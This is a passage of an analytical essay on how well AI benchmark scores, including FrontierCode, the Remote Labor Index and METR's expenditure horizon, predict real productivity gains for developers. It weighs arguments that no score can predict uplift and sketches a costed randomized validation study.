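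Some newer benchmarks strengthen particular assumptions behind predicting productivity from scores. FrontierCode addresses the assumption that a project would accept work that passes the grader. Maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and set the grading criteria, which include test quality and the project's conventions. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. An AI judge applies some of the criteria, so the score's reliability depends on how closely the judge agrees with maintainers.

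The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects, many of them outside software. It measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The index largely satisfies the premises that benchmark tasks are realistic and that work counted as successful is acceptable. It also provides some evidence of value, since a client paid for each original project.

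How much uplift that rise produces depends on how long people spend instructing the agent and checking its work. For a project that takes ten hours by hand, an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time saves time only if instructing and checking take less than 15 minutes. At a 41.3% success rate, the limit is just over four hours. The same increase in score could therefore make a large difference to someone who needs one hour for this work but none to someone who needs five.

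In July, METR (2026) proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person make equal progress on a problem. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated, very roughly, that each 1% improvement in training time costs $2,500 of human labour, so $3,000 buys 1.2%. If an agent achieves a 1% improvement with its first $1,000 but has reached only 1.2% after spending $3,000 in total, its expenditure horizon is $3,000.

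The estimated horizons ran from zero to about $3,000. These are small sums beside the roughly $250,000 of human effort that had gone into the contest, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made some. METR hadn't tested newer models such as Fable 5, the article adds. The measure uses a real problem that people are working on and counts progress per dollar, which is closer to value than a count of finished tasks. But the agents worked alone, and METR writes that an experiment comparing people with and without AI would be very informative, though difficult to organise.

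The table shows how far each kind of measure repairs the five premises.

| Measure | Tasks resemble real work | Work is acceptable | Covers a person using AI | Time saved becomes value | More software is delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCode | Partly | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly | Mostly | No | Partly | No |
| Expenditure horizon | For one problem | Partly | No | Partly | No |
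| RealHumanEval and Merali's experiments | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |

### Can the gap be closed?

There are serious arguments that no benchmark score will ever predict uplift reliably. Hua counts eight upgrades to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models between February and September 2026, so a six-month trial would report on models that most developers had already replaced. Once a firm has automated its reviews or learned what to delegate, the same model may bring a different gain, which would make a formula fitted the year before wrong. Becker also points out that measured productivity can keep rising after a benchmark has reached its ceiling.

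AI companies also try to raise benchmark scores, and if they train for a particular benchmark, its score can rise while their models' usefulness stays the same. Any relation between score and usefulness then no longer holds. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) warns that researchers may mistake gains on one benchmark for general improvement. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that, because the topics of METR's tasks are public, an AI company could inflate its models' time horizons even without intending to.

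The best reply is that researchers can keep making predictions as models are replaced, provided the relation between scores and uplift holds. Medicine faces a similar difficulty, because each new drug differs from those used to validate the surrogate. Weir and Taylor recommend wider use of conditional approvals, in which regulators provisionally accept a surrogate and reassess the drug once a trial has measured the final outcome. Forecasters could likewise accept a benchmark-based prediction provisionally and reassess it once a trial has measured uplift. A trial of last year's model also remains useful as another data point for estimating the relation. Keeping test tasks private makes them harder to train for, and repeating a trial with an old model would show how much of a change in uplift comes from people and firms adapting.

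This reply works for modest predictions, such as how much a new model will help a familiar group of developers over the next few months, but not for a single formula that converts scores into uplift for everyone. Merali's study of translators shows how much the relation between scores and uplift can differ between people in the same job. A large change in how people work, such as the move from code completion to several agents at once, could also suddenly make an old formula useless.

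### A feasible validation study

A study aimed at the modest goal could be short. Researchers would recruit 160 developers from similar companies and choose eight models whose benchmark scores span a wide range, all running in the same coding agent. A few of the models should have nearly equal scores, to test whether models with similar scores produce similar uplift. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index in the results Anthropic published in November.

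Each developer would bring 20 issues that were open before the researchers announced the study. The researchers would divide the issues into four batches of five and randomly assign a different model to each batch. Developers could run agents on all five issues at once, because the study would record the hours of attention each developer gave to the whole batch. Reviewers who didn't know which model the developer had used would decide when each change was acceptable, and time spent on repairs would count towards the batch's total.

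METR's first trial gives an idea of the precision. Its confidence interval implies that, after adjusting for forecast difficulty, the logarithm of task time had a standard deviation of about 0.62. With 400 tasks per model, the standard error of each model's average would be

0.62 / √400 = 0.031

or about 3%. The margin of error on a comparison between two models would then be about 9% either way. The whole study would cover 3,200 tasks. At two hours each and $150 an hour, it would cost about $960,000, and each developer would need only about a week of working time. If agents make task times more variable, or if the times within a batch tend to rise and fall together, the study would have to be larger.

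The researchers would fit the relation on the six older models and publish their predictions for the two newest before looking at those results. They should also make predictions from the models' release dates alone. Scores and usefulness have both tended to rise over time, so scores add nothing if they predict no better than release dates. Collecting developers' own estimates and estimates from transcripts for the same batches would extend LaLonde's comparison to those methods with little extra effort.

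Paying some participants to do one more batch without AI would show the total uplift as well as the differences between models, though only for people willing to do it. Repeating the study with maintainers of old codebases would test whether the relation holds for a different group. Testing whether the time saved becomes value, or whether companies release more software, would take a separate experiment in which whole teams receive a new model at randomly chosen times.
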